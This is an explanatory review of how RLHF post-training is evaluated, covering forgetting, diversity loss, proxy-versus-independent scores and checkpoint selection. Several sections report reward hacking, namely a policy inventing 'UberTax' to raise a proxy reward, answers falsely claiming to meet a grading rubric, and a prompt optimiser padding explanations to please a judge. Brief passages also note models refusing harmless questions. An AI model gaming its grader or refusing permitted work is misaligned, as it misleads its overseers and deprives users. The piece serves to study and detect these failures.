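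*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) measured output diversity using questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Liu sampled several answers to each question, grouped those with similar wording, and counted the questions whose answers all fell into one group. On 200 questions, this happened for 1.0% with the pretrained Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the instruction-tuned version. The rate was much lower in other model families, at 5.5% for an aligned Llama 3.2 3B and 0.5% for Tülu 3.

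Liu attributes the collapse to DPO because, in one model, Zephyr, the rate rose from 0% after pretraining to 1.5% after fine-tuning and 4.0% after DPO. The increase after DPO is a difference of five questions. Average entropy per token, which measures how widely the model spreads probability across possible next tokens, is stronger evidence. It fell from 1.175 nats after pretraining to 1.055 after fine-tuning and 0.776 after DPO. The choice of baseline again affects the result, since the fall is 34% from the pretrained model and 26% from the fine-tuned one.

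The single-group rate depends heavily on the method. On all 790 TruthfulQA questions, it was 40% when Liu compared wording and 79% when Liu compared embeddings. In a test on 50 questions, it dropped from 32% to 8% as the length limit rose from 40 to 200 tokens, but a test on 200 questions gave 33.5% at the 200-token limit. Liu worked alone with models compressed to 4 bits per weight, and the comparison of pretrained and instruction-tuned Qwen reflects all of the training after pretraining, not only RLHF. The direction of the effect is believable, but its size can't be assumed to hold for other models.

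Liu uses "alignment tax" in an unusual sense, to mean a loss of information about uncertainty. Developers sometimes sample several answers and treat disagreement as a sign that the model may be wrong. This method can't work on a question where the model always gives the same answer, whether right or wrong. Low diversity does no harm in other uses, such as when a model is asked for a capital city and names the right one every time.

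A model that loses diversity also loses ability if it can no longer find solutions it used to find occasionally. Pass@k measures this directly as the share of problems the model solves in at least one of k attempts. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) measured it on 500 of the maths prompts used in training. The model kept solving new problems but also kept failing ones it had solved before, so pass@1 improved only a little, and pass@32 fell. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model lose solutions even to problems it is training on, although the size of the effect varied between settings.

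### Why a score can fall without a lost skill

A lower benchmark score has at least four possible causes, and they call for different repairs.

| Cause | What the outputs look like | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed format | Right answer in a form the grader misses | Use a more tolerant grader, or put worked examples in the prompt |
| Refusals | The model declines harmless questions | Count refusals separately and compare the questions both models attempted |
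| Shorter answers | Steps of the working are missing | Ask for full working and compare answers of similar length |
| Forgotten skill | Wrong answers that survive the other tests | Retrain briefly and see how fast the skill returns |

Harmon and colleagues ran into the format problem with a model specialised for programming. When asked who was president of the US, it might answer and then add code that often contained further answers, which made it hard for the grader to extract the real one. Including worked examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Both models should get the same examples, since examples can teach a little of the task as well as the format.

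Adding one phrase to a prompt is sometimes enough to recover an ability that an aligned model seems to have lost. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) gave an aligned model a puzzle about coloured cars in a row of parking spaces. The model answered the first question correctly. The follow-up asked for the car colours in order from last to first, and the model responded with a general list of popular car colours, starting with black. When they added "According to the above passage", it gave the right order. The model could still read the passage but had stopped assuming that the follow-up question was about it.

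The effect of refusals can be calculated by comparing both models on the questions the policy answered. Suppose the reference model gets 70 of 100 questions right, while the policy refuses 12 and gets 61 of the other 88. Accuracy appears to have dropped by 9 points. If the reference model got 62 of those same 88 right, only one of the nine lost answers was a mistake and the other eight were refusals. A user still goes without a correct answer in all nine cases, but more maths training would not fix the eight refusals. Comparing the policy's 61 out of 88 with the reference model's 70 out of 100 would be wrong, because the refused questions may be easier or harder than the rest.

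Zhu and colleagues added an adapter, a small extra layer, to a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained only that layer on short solutions. A setting controls how strongly the adapter acts. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model solved 87.8% with the adapter off, using 3,667 tokens on average. At half strength it solved 86.4% with 2,291 tokens, and at three-quarters strength 70.9% with 480. The first cut in length therefore lowered accuracy by 1.4 points, and the second lowered it by another 15.5. The original weights never changed, so turning the adapter off restores the ability. A low length limit has the opposite bias, because it penalises a policy whose answers have grown too long to fit.

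A loss that survives all these checks is more likely to be real forgetting, but the ability may not be entirely gone. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a little retraining revived abilities that had seemed lost. If an ability returns much faster than it could be learned from scratch, the training probably suppressed it rather than erased it. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) makes a related distinction between a shift shared by all the old facts and drift specific to each one.

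### What studies of the alignment tax have found

In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of many sizes in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. After RLHF, the small models did worse on a wide range of tests. The 13 and 52 billion parameter models improved on tests without worked examples in the prompt and did about as well as before on tests with them. This pattern is consistent with RLHF helping the larger models use knowledge they already had, because worked examples had given them most of the same help before RLHF.

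This result is not a reliable size threshold for today's models, because the models tested were much weaker than current ones of the same size and training recipes have since changed. Harmon and colleagues, who examined almost 30 combinations of model and training, also found less forgetting in larger models, but losses in recent models depend on much more than size.

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned two pretrained models on conversations and then used DPO to train an adapter like the one described above. With the adapter at strength 0, the model is the fine-tuned baseline, and at strength 1 it is the DPO-trained model. Strength 2 exaggerates the effect of the preference training, roughly as if the KL penalty had been halved.

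| Strength | Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82.2 | 71.4 | 56.4 | 57.0 |
| 0.5 | 77.8 | 70.8 | 57.3 | 60.1 |
| 1 | 72.7 | 70.4 | 58.4 | 60.7 |
| 1.5 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 59.6 | 57.9 |
| 2 | 65.5 | 69.3 | 61.1 | 54.7 |

At double strength, Qwen's maths score fell 16.7 points, from 82.2 to 65.5, while its TruthfulQA score rose from 56.4 to 61.1. Zhu and colleagues suggest that TruthfulQA rose because the preference data reward honesty. The fall in maths was still large at normal strength, at 9.5 points. An average would have hidden most of the damage, because Qwen's mean score over these three benchmarks and a Chinese version of MMLU fell by only 3.9 points at double strength. The same preference data first improved Llama's maths and then damaged it as the strength increased, so a measurement at one strength could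 have suggested either that the data help maths or that they harm it.

The experiment doesn't establish what caused the fall. The models answered without worked examples, so changes in format or length may explain part of it. It is also unclear how far the result applies to ordinary DPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored by a language model, Qwen's second-turn score fell from 7.01 to 6.70 at normal strength and 5.58 at double strength. Zhu and colleagues attribute this drop to the preference data, which contain only single-turn conversations. But when they trained all the weights on the same data, the second-turn score rose to 7.80. So the data can't fully explain the drop, and the adapter itself may have caused some of it.

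Kim and colleagues studied which preference pairs harm a model's abilities. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, using either all of the roughly 44,000 pairs or 5% of them. Their selection method avoids pairs where the reference model already assigns one response a much higher probability than the other, pairs whose responses differ greatly in length, and pairs whose wording resembles the ability benchmarks. Preference accuracy in the table is the share of held-out pairs where the policy assigns the preferred response the higher probability.

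| | Before | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 68.8 | 66.2 | 68.2 | 68.5 |
| IFEval | 80.6 | 70.7 | 80.2 | 78.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 83.6 | 81.6 | 83.1 | 82.9 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 62.8 | 59.2 | 64.6 |
| GSM8K | 84.9 | 76.3 | 83.2 | 85.6 |
| Average drop | | 5.35 | 2.09 | 0.86 |
| Gain in preference accuracy | | 3.76 | 3.16 | 4.61 |

Using all the data hurt instruction following and maths most. Selecting data reduced the average drop from 5.35 to 0.86, but using a random 5% of the data achieved nearly three-quarters of that reduction. Most of the benefit seems to come from training on less data, which also means far fewer updates.

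The remaining gap between random and selected data comes largely from HumanEval, where the two models' scores differ by only nine of 164 problems. Without HumanEval, the average drops would be 0.79 for random data and 0.62 for selected data. Selection lost less than random choice in all four of Kim and colleagues' comparisons (two models, each trained for helpfulness and for harmlessness), so I wouldn't attribute the whole advantage to chance, but it is smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

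Testing each kind of pair separately is more informative. Training on the 20% of the data where the reference model had the weakest preference between the two responses lowered ability by 0.08 points, while training on the 20% with the strongest preference lowered it by 3.48. Because preference accuracy compares the probabilities of existing responses, these results don't show whether the policy writes better answers.

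### Whether on-policy training forgets less

Chen and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same tasks. They trained models on IFEval, MMLU or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown, then measured the average drop in score on tasks they hadn't trained on, including maths and safety tests. The supervised models learned from correct answers written by a larger model. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, trained each model on its own answers and gave a reward of 1 for a correct one. The table shows the gain on the trained task and the drop on the others, in points; a negative drop is an improvement.

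| Model and trained task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | GRPO: gain | GRPO: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

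A model may keep some of the skills it appears to lose in supervised training. After supervised training on Countdown, Llama's win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, fell from 41.6% to exactly 0. A model that had only become worse at conversation would still win occasionally. It seems more likely that Llama had started treating every request as an arithmetic puzzle. Worked examples in the prompt might partly undo this.

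In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) reached the same overall result with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on maths, science questions or tool use. They ran dozens of settings for each method and compared the best trade-offs, so a badly tuned baseline is a less likely explanation. With reinforcement learning, the model kept its older abilities almost intact, while with supervised training it lost more of them as it improved on the new task. Larger models had the same problem. In supervised runs at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, high accuracy on the science questions always came with substantial losses elsewhere.

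Both groups traced the difference to on-policy data. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from GRPO and saw about the same retention, except with Llama models trained on IFEval. Plain REINFORCE learned less than GRPO but also forgot little. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers still caused heavy forgetting when the researchers generated the answers only once, at the start. Generating them again at every epoch prevented most of the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, an offline preference method related to DPO, forgot about as much as supervised training. That may partly explain the losses under DPO in the previous studies, although neither group tested DPO itself.

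The four-response example shows why on-policy data might help. Suppose a checker accepts B and C and rejects A and D. A policy gets full marks if it gives only B and C, in any proportion. Reinforcement learning keeps the reference model's proportions, 0.30 to 0.19, so it gives B 61% of the time and C 39%, for a KL of −log 0.49 = 0.71 nats. Supervised training on a dataset in which every answer is C also leads to full marks, but with a KL of −log 0.19 = 1.66 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the perfect policy that has the smallest KL from its starting point.

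Individual tokens may be another part of the explanation. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised data contain many tokens that contradict the model's confident predictions, while the model's own output rarely contains such tokens. Leaving those tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting on the paper's benchmarks.

However, on-policy sampling isn't enough by itself to limit forgetting. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) analyses a method in which the model generates its own answers but imitates, token by token, a copy of itself that has seen extra information. The paper proves that this moves the policy further in KL divergence than the improvement requires, and predicts more forgetting as a result.

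Harmon and colleagues are the main dissenters. In the released reasoning models they examined, supervised and reinforcement-trained models forgot to a similar degree, so they reported the two together. This doesn't directly contradict the controlled experiments, because released models differ in data, scale and earlier training, and none of the comparisons isolated the training method. By contrast, *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found almost no loss of instruction following in several released models that developers had trained further with reinforcement learning. The controlled experiments are good evidence that on-policy data helps on narrow tasks with checkable answers, but it is less certain how much of the benefit remains in a full training pipeline.

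It also may not carry over to RLHF with a learned reward model, because both controlled studies used rewards that depended only on whether an answer was right or wrong. Many policies can usually earn the maximum for such a reward, and some are close to the reference model. A learned reward may instead keep increasing as the policy concentrates on one strange response. With the faulty reward in the four-response example, the only policy with the maximum reward always gives D. It is therefore the nearest such policy, but its KL from the reference model is still −log 0.01 = 4.6 nats.

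### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that KL divergence on the new task predicts how much a model forgets on other tasks. They use KL(π_ref‖π), the reverse of the direction used in the training penalty. This divergence averages over the reference model's responses and equals the rise in log-loss when the policy, rather than the reference model, predicts them.

They first tested the idea on a small network that classified images of digits and clothing, training it further on the digits alone and measuring how much it forgot about clothing. Over hundreds of runs with different methods and settings, a curve based on this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93% for the KL in the usual direction and 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. *CFA* (2026) also found, in models that handle images and text, that forgetting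 follows changes in output and not the size of the weight changes.

In another run, the researchers chose training labels that kept the KL divergence as small as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, which is good evidence that KL divergence matters more than the algorithm. The fit between KL divergence and forgetting was looser for language models, at 71%.

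Chen and colleagues tested the same KL in their own experiments and found a correlation of 0.52, which means a straight-line fit explains 27% of the variation. Their results for two small models show where the prediction fails. Each cell gives the drop on other tasks in points, then the KL in nats.

| Model and trained task | Own answers, generated once | Larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
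| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, IFEval | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, MMLU | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO had both the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. Between the two kinds of supervised training, though, the one with the higher KL caused more forgetting in only two of the six rows. KL tracks forgetting even less well across tasks. Llama had a KL of 70.6 nats under GRPO on Countdown and lost nothing, while Qwen had a KL of 3.0 nats under supervised training on MMLU and lost 14 points. KL adds up over the tokens of a response, so tasks with longer responses probably give larger values,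 and pooling the tasks may make the correlation look weaker than it is within a single task. Each KL estimate also uses only 100 examples.

*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) reports a similar failure with MMD, a different measure of distance between outputs. Two training runs drifted by almost the same amount, 0.01093 and 0.01092, but one kept 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%. The experiment was small and used MMD rather than KL, but it illustrates how a single distance can fail to show how much ability a model has lost.

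Within one task and one model, a large jump in KL is therefore a good reason to run the ability benchmarks before continuing training. A low KL is a weaker reason to skip them, since the Qwen model that lost 14 points had a lower KL than the Llama model trained with GRPO on MMLU, which lost 0.3.

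## Reading the three measurements together

Each of the three measurements (reward, an independent score and retained ability) can rise, fall or stay flat, which gives 27 combinations. The table covers the main ones. "Flat" means the change is smaller than the measurement's uncertainty.

| Reward | Independent score | Ability | Likely explanations | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Flat | Better answers, or a check that shares the proxy's errors | Verify a sample of answers, or have careful raters compare answers of equal length |
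| Up | Similarity up | Down | Gains on the trained task at the cost of other skills, or a change in format, refusals or length | Read the benchmark answers that newly fail, then regrade them more tolerantly |
| Up | Flat | Flat | An exploit that leaves quality alone, or a check too coarse to detect the gain | Remove the suspected exploit and score again |
| Up | Down | Flat | Reward hacking, or a false alarm from the check | Have people compare the same answers blind |
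| Up | Similarity down, human preference up | Flat | Good answers in different words, or answers that mislead raters | Check the facts in the preferred answers and add differently worded references |
| Up | Down | Down | Hacking combined with heavy drift | Test earlier checkpoints to find which score fell first |
| Down | Up | Flat | A proxy that undervalues some good answers | Have people judge the answers on which the two scores disagree most |
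| Down | Down | Down | A failing optimiser, for example with too high a learning rate | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with smaller updates |

Evaluators should apply the proxy and the independent check to the same responses. If they use different prompts for each, the scores can disagree just because one set is harder.

### Testing the explanations

*What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to search for information and cite it. Its reward was about 0.50 even though its share of exactly correct answers had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. The reward added up points for correctness, searching, citations and format, and the model could earn most of these points without a correct answer. The collapse happened again when the developers doubled the maximum length, so the length limit was not the main cause. That doesn't prove that the reward's structure was the cause. A more direct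 test is to give points for searching, citations and format only when the answer is correct, which raised accuracy in Li and colleagues' experiments.

Regrading can also separate real gains from exploits. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two models trained on science questions, with a language model grading their answers against a rubric. The first started from supervised fine-tuning and scored 0.830, while the second had first learned to imitate a teacher model on its own outputs and scored 0.894. But the first model's answers often claimed to meet the rubric without supplying the required content. A keyword search flagged such claims in 75.2% of its answers and 1.7% of the second model's. When the same grader rescored the flagged answers with instructions to ignore these claims, the models' scores became 0.404 and 0.889. The search only finds exploits that use the expected words, so other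 exploits could still be inflating the second model's score.

In *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with RLOO and found that reward and a judge's win rate rose while several abilities fell. The length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers. All figures are percentages.

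| Test | Before RLOO | After RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 3.5 | 18.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 5.2 | 7.3 |
| IFEval | 59.6 | 47.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.2 | 81.3 |
| MMLU | 62.7 | 62.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.5 | 38.2 |
| HellaSwag (plausible endings) | 58.4 | 43.5 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 71.9 | 53.6 |

The win rate rose by almost 15 points, but by only 2 after the length adjustment. Responses grew longer during training, so most of the apparent gain in the independent score probably came from length.

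Maths improved and MMLU stayed flat, so the abilities didn't all fall either. Evaluators usually score the last three tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the candidate texts, without having it write an answer. A model that has moved away from plainly continuing text may score worse on them even if it could still write the correct answers. Having it write its answers would test this. IFEval does use written answers, but some of its requests set a word limit, so breaking down the results by type of request would show whether length explains that drop too.

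The training prompts can also contribute to a loss of ability. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training a model after pretraining, found that RLHF on an unfiltered set of HH-RLHF prompts noticeably damaged other abilities, especially coding. If the loss of ability shrinks after retraining on filtered prompts, the choice of prompts explains at least part of it.

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) is an early example of similarity falling while human preference rises. People preferred the summaries from models trained on human feedback, but on Reddit posts those models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than supervised models when decoding always picked the most probable token. When sampling was more random, the feedback models scored higher. An evaluator should therefore check that a fall in similarity also appears under other decoding settings before trying to explain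 it.

### Classifying each step of training

*When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) applies the same idea to pairs of successive checkpoints. For each prompt, it records whether the proxy reward and a judge's score went up or down between the two checkpoints' responses.

| Proxy reward | Judge's score | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Stable alignment |
| Up | Down | Reward hacking |
| Down | Down | Optimisation collapse |
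| Down | Up | Proxy under-alignment |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Conservative stagnation |
| Only one of the two changes | | Mixed or ambiguous |

Adding a second judge allows a separate label, "evaluator gaming", for any step where the two judges' scores move in opposite directions. The name is too strong, because judges can disagree even when the policy hasn't exploited either of them.

The experiment used policies about the size of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 64 prompts from HH-RLHF. A Claude model and GPT-4o-mini acted as judges, each rating helpfulness from 1 to 10. Abahana classified 1,920 prompt-level transitions across all the settings. Hacking was most common under "aggressive" PPO, which had no KL penalty, and occurred there in 37 of 256 transitions (14.45%, 95% interval 10.16% to 18.75%). In one example from a related PPO run, the model recommended H&R Block and TurboTax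 to someone asking about tax software. Two hundred steps later, it recommended "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy reward rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

In 3 of 12 settings, the checkpoint averages showed no hacking, but individual prompts did. The interval for that 25% share runs from 0% to 50%, and in one of the three settings the missed hacking was a single transition out of 128.

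Much of this may not be hacking. The tolerance for change was 10⁻⁸, so almost any change in score counted. A small weight update can reword a response and shift both scores in either direction without making the policy better or worse. Under aggressive PPO, both scores moved in 120 transitions, with 26 in stable alignment, 37 in hacking, 27 in collapse and 30 in under-alignment. Random directions would put about 30 in each class, and differences of this size are common by chance. Raising the tolerance to 0.1 cuts the prompt-level hacking cases across all settings from 127 to 105, and the checkpoint-level cases from 4 to 0. A useful control would be to sample two sets of responses from the same checkpoint and count how many pairs fall in the hacking class.

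The intervals are probably also too narrow. They come from resampling transitions or settings, but the same 64 prompts recur throughout, and no training run was repeated with a different random seed.

Abahana also trained a classifier to predict hacking from measurements taken before each step. It caught 79% of the hacking transitions, but only 17% of its warnings were correct. The strongest predictor was a high earlier judge score, and a low earlier proxy reward also raised the predicted risk. Regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since unusually high scores tend to fall and unusually low ones tend to rise.

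Separate evidence also supports keeping prompt-level results. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models that answer questions about images and compared them with the fine-tuned models they started from. With one reward, the average judge score of a 32-billion-parameter model rose by 0.22 on a 10-point scale, but 26.4% of its responses were worse than before.

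They also tried to separate failures that training created from those the model already had. Their *newly rewarded failure rate* is the share of hacked responses among those that earned more proxy reward than the fine-tuned model's response to the same prompt. In several settings it was higher than the share of hacked responses overall, which they take as confirmation that training creates new failures. This shows that hacking was more common among responses that gained reward, but the fine-tuned model's response might also have been hacked and earned a lower reward. Labelling both responses and counting the prompts that went from sound to hacked would measure new failures directly.

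### A prompt edit that satisfied the judge

Similar divergences can occur without any change to a model's weights. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes production systems that review contracts. The model had to decide whether a clause broke the rules, quote the relevant text and explain its decision. A judge scored the explanation against a human reviewer's, and an optimiser, also a language model, rewrote the reviewing model's prompt to raise that score.

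The judge heavily weighted certain standard terms. The optimiser changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a boilerplate preamble full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in finding defects stayed the same.

Chance is unlikely to explain the 57-point rise. According to Wahi, rerunning an unchanged test suite usually changed the result by at most one case. The suites that graded explanations this way had fewer than 20 cases each, so one case was worth between 5 and 11 points. However, the two percentages can't have the same denominator in a suite that small (3 of 13 gives 23.1%, and 12 of 15 gives 80.0%), so the set of graded explanations may also have changed.

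The original 23.1% may also have been too low. In another case, Wahi's judge marked a correct explanation as a failure because it lacked a standard phrase. Some of the rise could therefore come from the judge passing correct explanations it would previously have failed. Precision can't settle this, because it measures which clauses the model flagged, not how well it explained them. Human ratings of the explanations from before and after the edit, with the preamble removed, would settle it.

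Biddulph and Carroll optimised prompts against flawed rewards, then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit, a simple edit that can't be made to a model's weights. The proxy reward fell and the true reward rose, which is good evidence that those instructions had caused the hacking.

### Why the proxy gap needs a common scale

It is tempting to reduce a case like this to one number by subtracting the true reward from the proxy reward. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, calls the result the *proxy gap*:

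g(π) = mean proxy reward of π − mean true reward of π.

Subtracting the true reward from the proxy reward makes sense if both use the same units. In Biddulph and Carroll's multiple-choice task, both were the share of questions that earned a point. A proxy reward of 0.89 and a true reward of 0.39 differ by 0.50, or 50 undeserved points per 100 questions.

A reward model's scores have no such units. In the four-response example, the policy at λ = 1 has a gap of 1.78 − 0.78 = 1.00, and the reference model has a gap of 0.06. Adding 10 to every proxy score would raise the policy's gap to 11 without changing the policy. Wahi suggests also reporting the change from the reference model's gap, which removes that offset and gives 0.94. But dividing the proxy scores and λ by 10 also leaves the policy unchanged, and the change in the gap drops to −0.01, so the hacking appears to have vanished.

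Dividing each score by its standard deviation under the reference model puts the scores in common units, but a gain of one standard deviation in proxy reward may not represent as much improvement as the same gain in quality. The direction of change is safer to compare because shifting or stretching either scale doesn't affect it, which is an advantage of Abahana's classification. Wahi recommends reporting both rewards separately even when the gap between them is meaningful, because the gap can grow while true quality rises.

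### Pareto dominance and combined scores

A policy *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every measurement and better on at least one. Dominance needs no common scale, because it compares reward only with reward and ability only with ability. Suppose method X has a reward of 2 and an ability score of 60, while method Y has a reward of 4 and an ability score of 56. Neither dominates the other, so both are on the Pareto frontier.

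*Value Alignment Tax* (2026) plots checkpoints this way, with the change in a value that training targeted against the side effects on other values. It draws separate frontiers for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, each made up of the checkpoints that no other checkpoint of the same method dominates.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam, an open-weight model, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. It describes the first figure as the highest among open-weight models on the Pareto frontier. Readers need both figures, because a model that refused everything would also be on that frontier, with 100% of harmful requests refused and 0% of harmless ones answered.

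To get a single ranking, evaluators often combine the measurements. One common method is min–max scaling, which *TML-Bench* (2026) uses for a leaderboard of data-science agents. It converts each score to

(score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score),

where the lowest and highest come from the methods in the comparison. The table averages the scaled reward and ability with equal weights.

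| Methods compared | X | Y | Added method |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y only | 0.50 | 0.50 | |
| With a method at reward 10, ability 55 | 0.50 | 0.225 | 0.50 |
| With a method at reward 3, ability 40 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

In the second row, rewards run from 2 to 10 and abilities from 55 to 60. Y therefore gets (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25 for reward and (56 − 55)/5 = 0.20 for ability, for an average of 0.225. In the last row, rewards run from 2 to 4 and abilities from 40 to 60, so Y gets 1 and 0.80, for an average of 0.90. The results for X and Y don't change between these rows, but X is ahead in the second and Y in the last. Y dominates the method whose inclusion puts Y ahead, so nobody would have chosen that method.

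The reversal happens because adding the method changes how many points of ability a point of reward is worth. Y scores 2 points higher than X on reward and 4 points lower on ability, so Y is better only if a point of reward is worth more than 2 points of ability. Min–max scaling makes a point of reward worth 5/8 = 0.625 points of ability in the first comparison and 20/2 = 10 in the second, though nobody chose either value.

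*The Evaluation Blind Spot* (2026) traces this problem to Belton and Gear, who showed in 1983 that adding an irrelevant option could reverse a ranking in a widely used decision method. The same problem affects leaderboards that rate models from pairwise votes. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) recalculated rankings with and without particular model families and found that including one family could move another model by up to four places relative to the rest.

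Other combined scores have similar problems, because the order of X and Y can depend on which other methods are compared. *Hypervolume* measures the area between a set of results and a reference point, and *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) puts that point slightly below the worst result on each axis among all the methods compared. With that reference point, X beats Y 4.4 to 4.2 when the comparison includes the method at (10, 55), but loses 4.4 to 39.6 when it includes the one at (3, 40). Averaging ranks avoids the problem of units because, as *What are the best systems?* (2022) points out, rescaling one task's scores can change an average of scores but not a ranking built from ranks. Even so, X and Y tie on average rank when the comparison includes the method at (10, 55), and Y wins when it includes the one at (3, 40).

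*SAHOO* (2026), a framework for systems that improve themselves, divides the gain in quality by the amount of drift. This ratio doesn't depend on which other methods are being compared, but it can favour a model that has barely changed. A gain of 1 with a drift of 0.1 gives a ratio of 10, while a gain of 10 with a drift of 2 gives a ratio of 5.

If a project needs a single score, the evaluator can choose how much weight to give each measurement before seeing any results, and publish those weights. Readers who value ability differently can then recalculate the ranking.

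### Choosing a checkpoint

The same conflict arises within one training run, because a developer has to pick a checkpoint to release. The figures below are invented.

| Checkpoint | Reward gain | Independent score | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 50 | 70 |
| A | 0.8 | 56 | 69.5 |
| B | 1.5 | 60 | 68.4 |
| C | 2.1 | 61 | 64 |
| D | 2.6 | 57 | 61 |

Choosing by reward gives D, and choosing by the independent score gives C. Choosing the best independent score among checkpoints with ability of at least 68 gives B. B and C both dominate D on independent score and ability. On reward and ability, nothing dominates D because it has the highest reward. A frontier with proxy reward on one axis can therefore include a policy that badly hacks the reward.

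The choice between B and C depends on whether C's one-point lead is real. If the independent score is a percentage from 1,000 prompts, its standard error is about 1.5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance. The 4.4-point loss of ability is less likely to be due to chance.

Because of sampling error, a checkpoint can pass an ability floor even if its true ability is below it. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, a checkpoint with a true ability of 67 has about a 25% chance of scoring 68 or more. The more checkpoints a developer tries, the more likely it is that one passes by luck, so the final evaluation should measure ability again on new questions.

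Published selection rules differ mainly in the score they use. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the reward on the hardest recent training examples. *PragReST* (2026), which trains models to understand implied meaning, uses the training reward on newly generated questions. This keeps the test benchmarks out of the selection, but the rule can still select a hacked checkpoint because the policy was trained against the same scorer. The benchmarks would still show the damage afterwards. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares three signals: accuracy on validation questions, the probability the model gives to the correct answers, and agreement with the answers of other checkpoints. Agreement needs no labels, but it would presumably give a higher score to a checkpoint that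 makes the same errors as most others.

The score used to choose a winner tends to be too high for that winner, so it can't also be the final test. In Wahi's first paper, the prompt chosen for a judge matched the reference labels on 80% of a 15-item tuning set, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If the full set included those 15, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Part of that drop may come from a difference in labelling, since people labelled the 15 and a calibrated model labelled the rest.

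Hiding the test cases from the optimiser is not enough if developers keep consulting the test score. Wahi notes that even an aggregate score leaks information when developers repeatedly let it influence which version they keep or when they stop training. The final test also needs both new prompts and a different evaluator.

*Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit* (2026) chose its checkpoint on 150 development examples and fixed the choice before testing on 945 others. With only 150 examples, the paper could have chosen a checkpoint slightly worse than the best one, but the 945 test examples would still give an unbiased estimate of the chosen checkpoint's score.

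## Comparing PPO, GRPO, DPO and other RLHF algorithms fairly

Most evidence about which RLHF algorithm works best comes from papers that introduce a new one. Li (2026) points out in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* that each of these papers uses its own models, data and tests, which makes comparisons between papers unreliable. A fair comparison changes only the algorithm, which is hard because the algorithms learn from different kinds of data.

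### What to hold equal

All the methods should start from the same fine-tuned model and train on the same prompts. They should also use the same preference data, so the evaluator should train the reward model for PPO, GRPO and RLOO on the pairs that DPO uses. If the reward model is trained on a larger or cleaner dataset, PPO may win only because it had better data.

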